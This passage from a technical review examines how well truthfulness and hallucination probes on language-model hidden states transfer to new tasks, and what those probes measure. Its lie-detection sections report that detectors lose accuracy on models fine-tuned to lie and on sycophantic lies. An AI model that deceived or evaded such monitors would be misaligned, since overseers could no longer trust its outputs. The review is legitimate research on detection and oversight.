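Larger models were not more robust to noise. With the neural-network probe, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the steepest decline of the models compared, although it handled negation best in Bao and colleagues' tests. Gemma-3 4B had the shallowest decline. The exact rates of decline are uncertain, though, because Haller and colleagues give a slope of −1.76 for the neural network on MMLU in one place and −0.53 in another.

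The experiment doesn't cover ordinary paraphrases. Haller and colleagues say it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough. Users are far more likely to rephrase a question than to write like Yoda, so the experiment leaves out a kind of variation that many detectors would need to handle.

### Instructions around the statement

Changing the surrounding prompt can also change the direction a probe needs. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for statements on their own with probes for statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the two probe directions had a cosine similarity near 0, meaning they were almost perpendicular.

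Probes trained on bare statements didn't transfer consistently to the version with the instruction. For simple facts and their negations, the AUROC dropped sharply at some layers but not at others. For statements that required counting, it was much lower throughout. The AUROC of probes for arithmetic dropped less.

Further tests suggest that much of the change in direction comes from the cue that an answer is due, more than from the question itself. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out the word "Answer", the probes pointed in nearly the same direction as those for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with an irrelevant sentence, the directions still differed, though by less than before. Probe builders should therefore collect training data with the same template that the finished system will use, including its final words.

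The instruction sometimes improved transfer between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple factual statements without the instruction, but the average AUROC with it was 0.96. The benefit differed between model families, and in the Gemma models it appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts.

### New tasks

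Even a small change of task can make a probe work less well. In their counting experiments, Poulis and colleagues used the same facts about cities but varied the number of steps needed to judge a statement. A probe trained on single facts also worked on statements that join two facts with "and", but it did not work well on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

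Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained usable information that the first probe missed. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same list length, most of the drop in accuracy came between two cities and three. Judging a list of two may not require counting, since it's enough to check whether both cities are in the country. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out that sentence length contributes to the drop.

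A probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Little of that low score can be attributed to poor transfer, because even a probe trained on three-step sums separated true ones from false ones poorly.

#### Ten datasets and a hidden inversion

Orgad and colleagues ran a broader test, training probes on each of ten datasets and testing them on the others. The datasets include trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and the main results are for Mistral-7b-instruct. Most scores are above 0.5, which could suggest that probes usually transfer.

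However, each score is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.2 appears as 0.8. Orgad and colleagues chose this measure so that a reversed signal would still count as a signal. This is sensible for studying what models represent, but anyone who wants to use the probe cannot tell from the score whether its signal is reversed. No score can be below 0.5, and a useless probe will usually score slightly above it, because random deviations from 0.5 in either direction raise the score.

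Their second grid is more informative because it subtracts from each probe's score the score of an output-level method that needs no training, the lowest token score in the exact answer. The transferred probes rarely did better than this method. On TriviaQA, the output-level method has an AUROC of 0.75 and a probe trained on TriviaQA has 0.85, so a transferred probe that only matches the output-level method scores 0.10 below the trained one. On Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in how models interpret pronouns, the corresponding scores are 0.53 and 0.92, so a transferred probe that matches the output-level method is close to chance.

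Orgad and colleagues conclude that the apparent transfer probably comes from information already available in the output. Equal scores don't prove this, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different errors. But the grid does show that there is usually little reason to prefer a transferred probe to a method that needs no labels.

Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills. This held among three datasets that depend on recalling facts and among three that depend on common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has several representations of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. They couldn't explain some patterns, including an asymmetry in transfer between trivia and mathematics.

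#### Do different tasks have different truth directions?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation by training linear probes on seven datasets and comparing the probes' directions, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both sets of general-knowledge questions, had a similarity above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's dataset. Probes for biology and mathematics transferred poorly to other subjects.

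"Orthogonal" in the title means perpendicular, which overstates the result. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, not 90. Hidden states in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Probes with a cosine similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 are therefore much more alike than two random directions would be.

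Pairs of probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost. Azizian and colleagues say the geometry causes the losses, but this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained and doesn't establish a cause.

Two logistic-regression probes can also point in different directions when the average difference between true and false statements is the same in both training tasks. In the earlier example comparing logistic regression with the mass-mean probe, true statements averaged (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and logistic regression gave the direction (0.5, 8) because the first number was much noisier. In a second task with the same averages but the two variances swapped, it would give (8, 0.5). The cosine similarity between the two directions is only about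 0.12. If the noise is normally distributed, moving the first probe to the second task reduces its AUROC from almost 1.0 to 0.77. A change in variation unrelated to truth can therefore produce both of the effects that Azizian and colleagues observed.

They also trained sparse probes, which give most of the numbers in a hidden state a weight of zero. Most pairs of these probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. This supports their account but isn't conclusive either, because a sparse probe tends to keep only one of several numbers that carry the same information, and it may keep a different one in each task.

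In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, most tasks form separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differ much less than the tasks do. Training data from one task therefore covers only a small region of the space in which a probe would have to work.

#### Retrieved documents

The lowest scores come from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth, where a model writes from supplied material, and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One of the detectors, ReDeEP, isn't an ordinary probe. It compares how much the model draws on the supplied text with how much its feed-forward layers add. Another uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features. These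 are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks together | RAGTruth, each task separately | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.50 |

All the scores on SQuAD are close to chance. But the first column exaggerates how much the detectors lost, because the type of task in RAGTruth is an unintended clue to whether a response contains a hallucination. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarizing news, and describing businesses from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions but in only about half of the other responses. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71, about the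 same as several of the detectors. The business data are in JSON format, which a linear probe can recognize from the hidden states without error.

The column for separate tasks removes this clue. There, SAPLMA's score was already low, between 0.55 and 0.60, and went to 0.55. The linear probe fell further, from at least 0.64 to 0.51. If OpenHalDet also scores the three tasks together, the same clue may have raised SAPLMA's RAGTruth scores in that benchmark, which were between 0.70 and 0.78.

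The datasets were also labelled differently, by human annotators for RAGTruth and by a larger Llama model that judged answers against reference answers for SQuAD. Even a perfect detector of what the annotators marked might therefore lose some accuracy on SQuAD. This difference can't explain everything, because probes also transferred poorly between the three RAGTruth tasks, which have the same kind of labels. Linear probes trained on one of these tasks and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56, and SAPLMA scored between 0.46 and 0.65.

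Methods without a trained classifier can also do worse on new data. ReDeEP has no classifier to train, but it does have settings to tune. Dubanowska and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents. It scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

#### From simple statements to answers and lies

A probe can still do better than chance after a large change of task. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements about six topics, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. About 55% of the answers were correct. The best probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct, so it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the correct ones. Such a probe would be useful as a first filter, but it would accept most of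 the wrong answers.

On MMLU, the probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. A mixture of clearly true and false statements can therefore be better training data than examples of the target task, at least when those examples are hard. In contrast, Orgad and colleagues trained each probe in their grid on a single dataset. Varied training data may help more generally, since *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports better transfer from training on more than 40 datasets.

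Bürger and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on 52 scenarios in which a prompt leads Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lie. Their method, which estimates the general truth direction separately from the one that depends on negation, identified lies with about 95% accuracy. Logistic regression reached 79% and contrast-consistent search 73%. These results are much better than those on SQuAD, but lying differs from hallucinating because a model that lies on request has usually processed the correct answer, which a hallucinating model may never have had.

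*Did You Lie*, a study of lie detectors, varies the language model instead of the text. It trains 13 models to lie and compares them with models prompted to lie. When the lies were prompted, detectors did better on more capable models. Every detector that used hidden states or token probabilities was much less accurate on the models trained to lie.

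## Can broader training or better design make probes transfer?

Broader training and better design have both helped probes transfer, but neither had solved the problem by late 2026. Researchers have trained probes on many datasets at once, changed the text or hidden states that the probe receives, and changed the labels it learns. Most of these methods do better on new data than an ordinary probe. The value of this improvement depends on how much the new data differed from the training data, and on whether a method that needs no labels would have done as well.

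### More varied training data

A probe trained on one dataset can rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the labels there, such as the length of the answer. Training on many datasets should discourage this, because the same feature is unlikely to correlate with the labels in all of them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, tests this idea with 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task. (The hyperplane is a linear probe's flat boundary.) They trained on 41 datasets and tested on the other eight, which covered three tasks not used in training: answering factual questions briefly, summarizing news and choosing how a text continues.

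These are the average accuracies on the eight test datasets for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| All 49 datasets, including the test dataset's own training data | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic-regression probe in the first row scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA itself. Varied training closed about 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%, so the probes beat this output-level method by only about five points. The margin was 12.8 points for the mass-mean probe on Mistral-7b, but 1.2 on Llama-2-13b-chat.

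The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Training on ten examples per dataset, about 410 in total, worked about as well as training on 800 per dataset. Someone building a detector would therefore do better to label a few answers from each of many sources than thousands from one.

The training data included two sets of trivia and search questions with the answers rewritten as full sentences, and the tests included the short-answer versions of the same two sets. This overlap doesn't explain the result, because leaving both out raises the averages slightly, to 69.8% and 72.2%.

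A more serious concern is that a probe could learn to recognize GPT-4's style. Where a dataset had no ready-made false answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write them, while the true answers came from the dataset. GPT-4 also wrote the false summaries in the summarization tests, so the same clue would carry over. When the researchers retrained the whole language model on all 49 datasets, it reached 99.4% on one set of news summaries, which is suspiciously high for a test of facts. The three datasets on continuing a text should be less affected, since they come with wrong options. The two probes averaged 66% and 68% on these, so some transfer remains without this clue.

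None of the answers came from the model under study, either. A small experiment in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe separated TruthfulQA's listed true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.943. The mass-mean direction from the same data scored 0.477 on the model's own answers to questions from the same dataset. Results on supplied answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works on a model's own output. Azizian and colleagues did use the model's own answers. In their tests, a mixture of 16 neural-network probes trained on six tasks did no better on a seventh than a linear probe with the same training.

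### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that the reports of successful and failed transfer are compatible. On their account, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these. It transfers if the general part dominates and fails if the domain-specific part does, so a failure doesn't rule out a general direction. Bürger and colleagues' general and negation-dependent directions are a small example of this.

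The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statement, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on the dishonest-person data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round.

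To isolate the directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly find a direction and delete it:

1. Train a linear probe on all the domains together and record its direction v.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state, using h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²)v, and train a new probe on what is left. Repeating this gives several perpendicular directions that each work across domains.
3. Once the shared directions are gone, train probes on one domain at a time to find directions specific to it.

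The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate in every domain. The specific directions remained accurate in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The new probes transferred to some domains but not to others, which is the evidence for directions of intermediate generality.

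A probe trained on all the domains, including both kinds of lying, did well on all of them. No domain was new to it, so this result doesn't show transfer. The probe could also do well without finding a feature that the domains share. Suppose truth changes only the first number of the hidden state in one domain and only the second number in another. A probe that adds the two numbers works in both domains, but it does no better than chance in a third domain where truth changes only the third number. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions could be combinations like this. Adding a general direction to the model's computation slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions strengthened it.

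They also propose a better way to compare two probes than ordinary cosine similarity:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The formula gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states barely vary. It accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the earlier example with two noisy numbers, it gives 0.52, while the ordinary cosine gives 0.12.

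The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on that domain and is nearly always right there, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right, which makes the close fit less surprising. The measure explains why the ordinary cosine understated how much probes have in common, but it can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because finding w_B requires labels.

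A detector's training should therefore cover every kind of error that matters. Ying and colleagues recommend using the most diverse data possible and warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". Further training of the language model can also change how well probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on the flattering lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

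### Adding a question to the input

PRISM is meant to improve transfer without additional training data for the probe. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, reason that a model's hidden states mostly serve to predict the next word, so they contain much information about the topic that is unrelated to truth. They therefore place each statement inside a question, "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", and train the probe on the hidden state at the end. The model's next word should then depend on whether the statement is true, which should make truth more prominent in the hidden state whatever the topic.

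In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues computed the mass-mean direction for each of Azaria and Mitchell's six topics. Prompting with a similar question brought the directions for different topics closer together, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.46 to 0.79.

They then trained SAPLMA on one topic and tested it on the others. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the prompt raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 77.4%. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 61.7%, so using the hidden states improved considerably on the model's own answers. For probes trained on affirmative statements, accuracy rose from 49% to 73% on negated statements and from 52% to 75% on statements joined by "and", but was still only 53% on statements joined by "or".

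The six topics share a sentence style, so this is a fairly mild test. More varied training may also produce much of the same gain. With five training topics and no prompt, Azaria and Mitchell reached 71% at the last layer of a closely related model and 83% at a middle layer. With one topic and a prompt, PRISM reached 77% at the last layer and 79% at a middle layer.

The probe needs no labels from the target topic, but Zhang and colleagues used labels from all six topics to choose among ten prompts. With a mass-mean probe, each of the ten beat having no prompt by at least 13 points, so the improvement did not depend on picking the best one. The gain was smaller on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA, where training and test questions came from mostly different categories. SAPLMA's AUROC rose from 0.64–0.67 to 0.69–0.72, depending on how strictly they graded the answers. Because the prompt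 surrounds the finished text, a detector also has to run that text through the model again.

### Removing the question from the answer

Question-answer orthogonal decomposition (QAOD) changes the hidden state after the model has computed it. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, suspect that probes fail on a new subject because the hidden state of an answer still reflects the question's subject. They take the hidden state at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A, and subtract the part of h_A that lies along h_Q:

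v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / |h_Q|²)h_Q

Suppose h_Q is (2, 1) and h_A is (3, 4). Then h_A·h_Q is 10 and |h_Q|² is 5, so the part of h_A along h_Q is (10/5) × (2, 1) = (4, 2). Subtracting this from h_A leaves v = (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to h_Q. Yao and colleagues compute v at several layers, keep the numbers that best separate right from wrong answers in the training data, and feed them to a small neural network.

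They trained on three sets of general questions and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, without using any BioASQ labels. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | SAPLMA, transferred | QAOD, transferred | QAOD, trained on BioASQ | Comparing ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
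| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The transferred QAOD probe loses only about two points compared with the same design trained on BioASQ, a far smaller loss than SAPLMA's. A second version, which also receives the question's hidden state, reaches 0.81 to 0.86 when trained on BioASQ, so labels from the target would still help. The last column shows SINdex, a method that compares repeated answers, needs no labels, and beats the transferred probe on all four models. Yao and colleagues therefore offer a detector that is slightly less accurate than SINdex but much faster, since QAOD adds only about 2% to the time taken to write an answer.

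The subtraction accounts for only part of the gain over SAPLMA. When Yao and colleagues kept the rest of the design but used the answer's hidden state unchanged, the AUROC was 0.66 on Qwen3-14B and 0.72 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Using both the question and the answer without subtraction gave 0.70 and 0.76, so the subtraction added little more than 0.01 on the larger model.

A probe that used only the question, and so couldn't judge the answer, scored 0.71 and 0.73, within six points of the full method. Much of what transfers may therefore be information about which questions are hard. The subtraction wouldn't remove this information, because it deletes only one direction from a vector of thousands of numbers. BioASQ covers a new subject but uses the same task, and Yao and colleagues haven't tested the method on mathematics or long-form text. All the results come from one target dataset and one random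 seed.

### Changing the labels

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, change the labels instead. In an ordinary dataset, wrong answers may be longer than right ones, and a probe can learn the length. The November 2026 study adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trains the probe to predict whether that word is correct:

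| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | 1 |
| Canberra | False | 0 |
| Sydney | True | 0 |
| Sydney | False | 1 |

The four combinations are equally common in training, so the label is as likely to be 1 as 0 whatever the answer or the added word. The probe can't predict the label from either one alone and has to combine the two.

Bhandari and colleagues trained a neural-network probe on answers to TriviaQA that the models had written themselves. They tested it on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, with no labels from either. The comparison is with a conventional probe that predicts right or wrong at the end of the answer:

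| Model | HaluEval, conventional | HaluEval, new labels | PopQA, conventional | PopQA, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The probe trained on the new labels scores higher in five of the six cases, by about five points on average over all six. On TriviaQA, the conventional probe scores higher for two of the three models. It may have learned clues specific to TriviaQA, which would explain this pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The two probes also use hidden states from different tokens, and the added word may help for the same reason PRISM's question does.

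The labels also only partly block shortcuts. Suppose 70% of long answers are wrong and 70% of short ones are right. A neural network could learn to output 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and be right 70% of the time without any information about the facts. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A linear probe can't combine two separate features in this way, so its results are cleaner evidence in this respect. The best-fitting linear probe on TriviaQA scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA.

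Both test sets were new to the probe, but like TriviaQA they consist of factual questions. The models are small, with at most about three billion parameters. The main comparisons are with other probes, so it isn't clear whether asking the model directly would have done as well.

### How far transfer had recovered by late 2026

| Method | How new were the test data? | Labels from the target? | Score on those data | Output-level method on the same data |
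|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 41 datasets | New tasks, some shared questions | No | 69% to 70% accuracy | 65% (asking the model) |
| Training on all domains | Not new | Yes | High in every domain | None given |
| PRISM | New topics, same sentence style | Only to choose the prompt | 77% accuracy | 62% (asking the model) |
| QAOD | New subject, same task | No | AUROC 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.81 (ten samples) |
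| True-or-false labels | New question sets, same task | No | AUROC 0.57 to 0.74 | None given |

Within factual question answering, a well-designed probe can now give a useful signal on a new dataset, where many earlier probes were close to chance. Transfer to a different task is still unreliable. *Grounding Probes* (October 2026) studied probes that use a second model's hidden states. Those trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which could explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't work for the summary scores.

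Some favourable results partly reflect easier test questions. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a probe trained on questions about scientists scored 0.758 on a set covering several other domains, and 0.932 with added features from deliberately disturbed runs of the model. Both scores are higher than those on the scientist questions (0.729 and 0.862), probably because the new questions were easier to classify. Mrykhin and Malykh found a clearly meaningful result for their prompt embedding probes on only one of three held-out datasets, and call robust transfer an open challenge.

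A few labels from the target dataset don't fully solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues adapted probes for Mistral-7B using 500 labelled examples from a new dataset. Over six pairs of datasets, the adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, against 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target. They therefore had less than half of the fully trained probes' advantage over guessing, though Lee and colleagues describe the result as rapid recovery. A comparison with a new probe trained from scratch on the same 500 examples would be more useful.

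A probe that still ranks answers fairly well on new data may need a different cut-off. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tried to ensure that no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh would pass as correct. With the default cut-off, 34% passed on average, and in the worst fifth of cases at least 69% did. A much stricter method of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

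## What does the probed direction represent?

Even if a probe transferred to every new dataset, it would still be unclear what it measures. Ranking statements by any of several other properties gives nearly the same order as ranking them by truth, so a high AUROC doesn't show which property the probe measures. To tell two candidate properties apart, researchers need statements for which the two differ.

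| What the direction might represent | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| The model's belief | A false claim that the model treats as true in everything it writes |
| The model's confidence | A misconception the model repeats on every try, or a lucky guess |
| The probability of the text | "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false but has a probable ending |
| What a speaker in the context would say | A flat-earther's answer about the shape of the Earth |
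| The answer the prompt asks for | A correct answer after an instruction to answer wrongly |
| A quirk of the dataset | A true statement worded like the training set's false ones |

Many researchers hope that the probed direction represents the model's beliefs. Even an ideal probe could detect an error only if the model's computation contained information that distinguished the error from a fact. Researchers disagree about whether real probes track that information or something that usually accompanies it.

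### What accuracy can't establish

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labelled data can't settle whether a probe detects truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute, which rules out claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. Researchers can remove some of these correlations, for instance by adding negated sentences, but to remove all of them they would need statements that nobody can label with confidence.

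Doubtful labels add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the sentence that humans have five senses, a common belief that is not clearly true. If the sentence is labelled "true", a probe that tracks common belief will match the label, but one that tracks truth may not.

This argument applies to any classifier that learns from examples. It shows that accuracy can't rule out the alternatives, but it doesn't show that a model's hidden states contain them. It would be odd for a model to compute "true and easy to check online." "Widely believed" is a more plausible alternative, because models learn from what people write. TruthfulQA separates it from truth, since its false answers are popular misconceptions, and the inference-time intervention probes reached 83% accuracy there. But those probes were trained on other TruthfulQA answers, so they could have used differences in wording.

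A probe's output needn't match the model's degree of belief either. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they contradict his views. Training likewise adjusts a probe to reduce its errors, regardless of how the model uses the hidden states.

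Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so it can use a wider range of statements. Burns and colleagues rely on the premise that few features of a model besides truth are consistent across negation. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that many properties are. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

"True and widely believed" therefore passes the test just as "true" does.

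*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency requirement. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" to every question about an animal and "No" to every other question. For "Are cats reptiles?", it gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version. The two numbers add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. Both terms are also 0 for every other question, so the probe has a perfect loss even though its answers don't depend on what is true.

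A linear probe can find such a solution only if the hidden states allow it, so the proof alone doesn't show that training goes wrong in practice. The paper's experiments show that it does in some settings, where unsupervised methods produced classifiers that predicted a different prominent feature instead of knowledge. The probe that learned to detect negation in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests is a similar case. The paper concludes that these methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent. On some datasets that feature may be truth, which could explain the method's moderate success in the original tests.

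### Four criteria for belief

Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. They say this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text, and whether any model does is an empirical question.

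To make the question testable, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** The representation should be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. A person interpreting an unknown language would likewise start with whether it's raining, and leave monetary policy for later.
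- **Coherence:** A statement and its negation should get opposite values, and two phrasings of one fact should get the same value. The method should also work on combinations of statements, such as two facts joined by "and".
- **Uniformity:** The same way of decoding the representation should work in every subject. If the direction is reversed in another subject, that counts as a different code, so the inverted probes described earlier fail this criterion.
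- **Use:** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, for the reasons above. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model could track truth with a different code for every topic, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a topic without labelled examples from that topic. Ying and colleagues found that some directions are general and others are specific to one domain, which suggests that models meet the uniformity criterion only partly.

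The use criterion would have exposed the problem with the uncle, because he never acted on the reversed forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of a test for use, in which a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. Such tests are hard to design in general because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. For example, a model that aims to deceive also does better with accurate beliefs.

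### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark offer direct evidence that the model uses the probed direction. They first looked for the hidden states that affect Llama-2-13B's verdict on a statement. They gave the model a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Replacements affected the verdict in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The hidden states at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the verdict, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

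They then added a probe's direction to those hidden states while the model judged translations of Spanish words. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own scoring, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For false statements, the effect is

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises D for the false statements to 0.5. The effect is the increase divided by the original gap, 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently with the direction added as it labels true ones without it. For true statements, the researchers subtracted the direction and measured the opposite change.

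| Probe and training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search, cities and negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mass-mean, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
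| Logistic regression, probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The mass-mean direction from statements about cities almost fully controls whether the model judges statements about Spanish words to be true or false, so it can't represent only facts about cities. The first three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the 13-billion-parameter model differ greatly, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the probed direction.

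The last two rows come from a control for text probability. Marks and Tegmark collected text that states no facts and ends with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on this text learns to recognize probable wording. It did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. One such dataset is negated statements about cities (correlation −0.63), because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". The truth probes must therefore use something besides text probability.

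The interventions support this conclusion less well than the classification results do. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction for probable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, more than the 0.26 and 0.53 of a mass-mean direction trained on number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark can't fully explain this, but suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the test statements may be responsible. With a correlation that high, shifting either could change the verdict. Negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would make a better test.

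The prompt also asks the model for a verdict and gives two worked examples before the test statement. A direction that represented "the answer here is TRUE" might pass the same test. Herrmann and Levinstein count the experiment as evidence that the model uses the direction, but point out that comprehensive tests across tasks don't yet exist.

### Equally probable sentences and equally hard questions

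Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, controlled for text probability by choosing false statements that were about as probable under the model as the true ones. Azaria and Mitchell had chosen false values at random, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". For each true statement, Servedio and colleagues inserted every alternative value from the table and measured the perplexity of each version. They kept the statement only if its true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, then picked a false version whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one.

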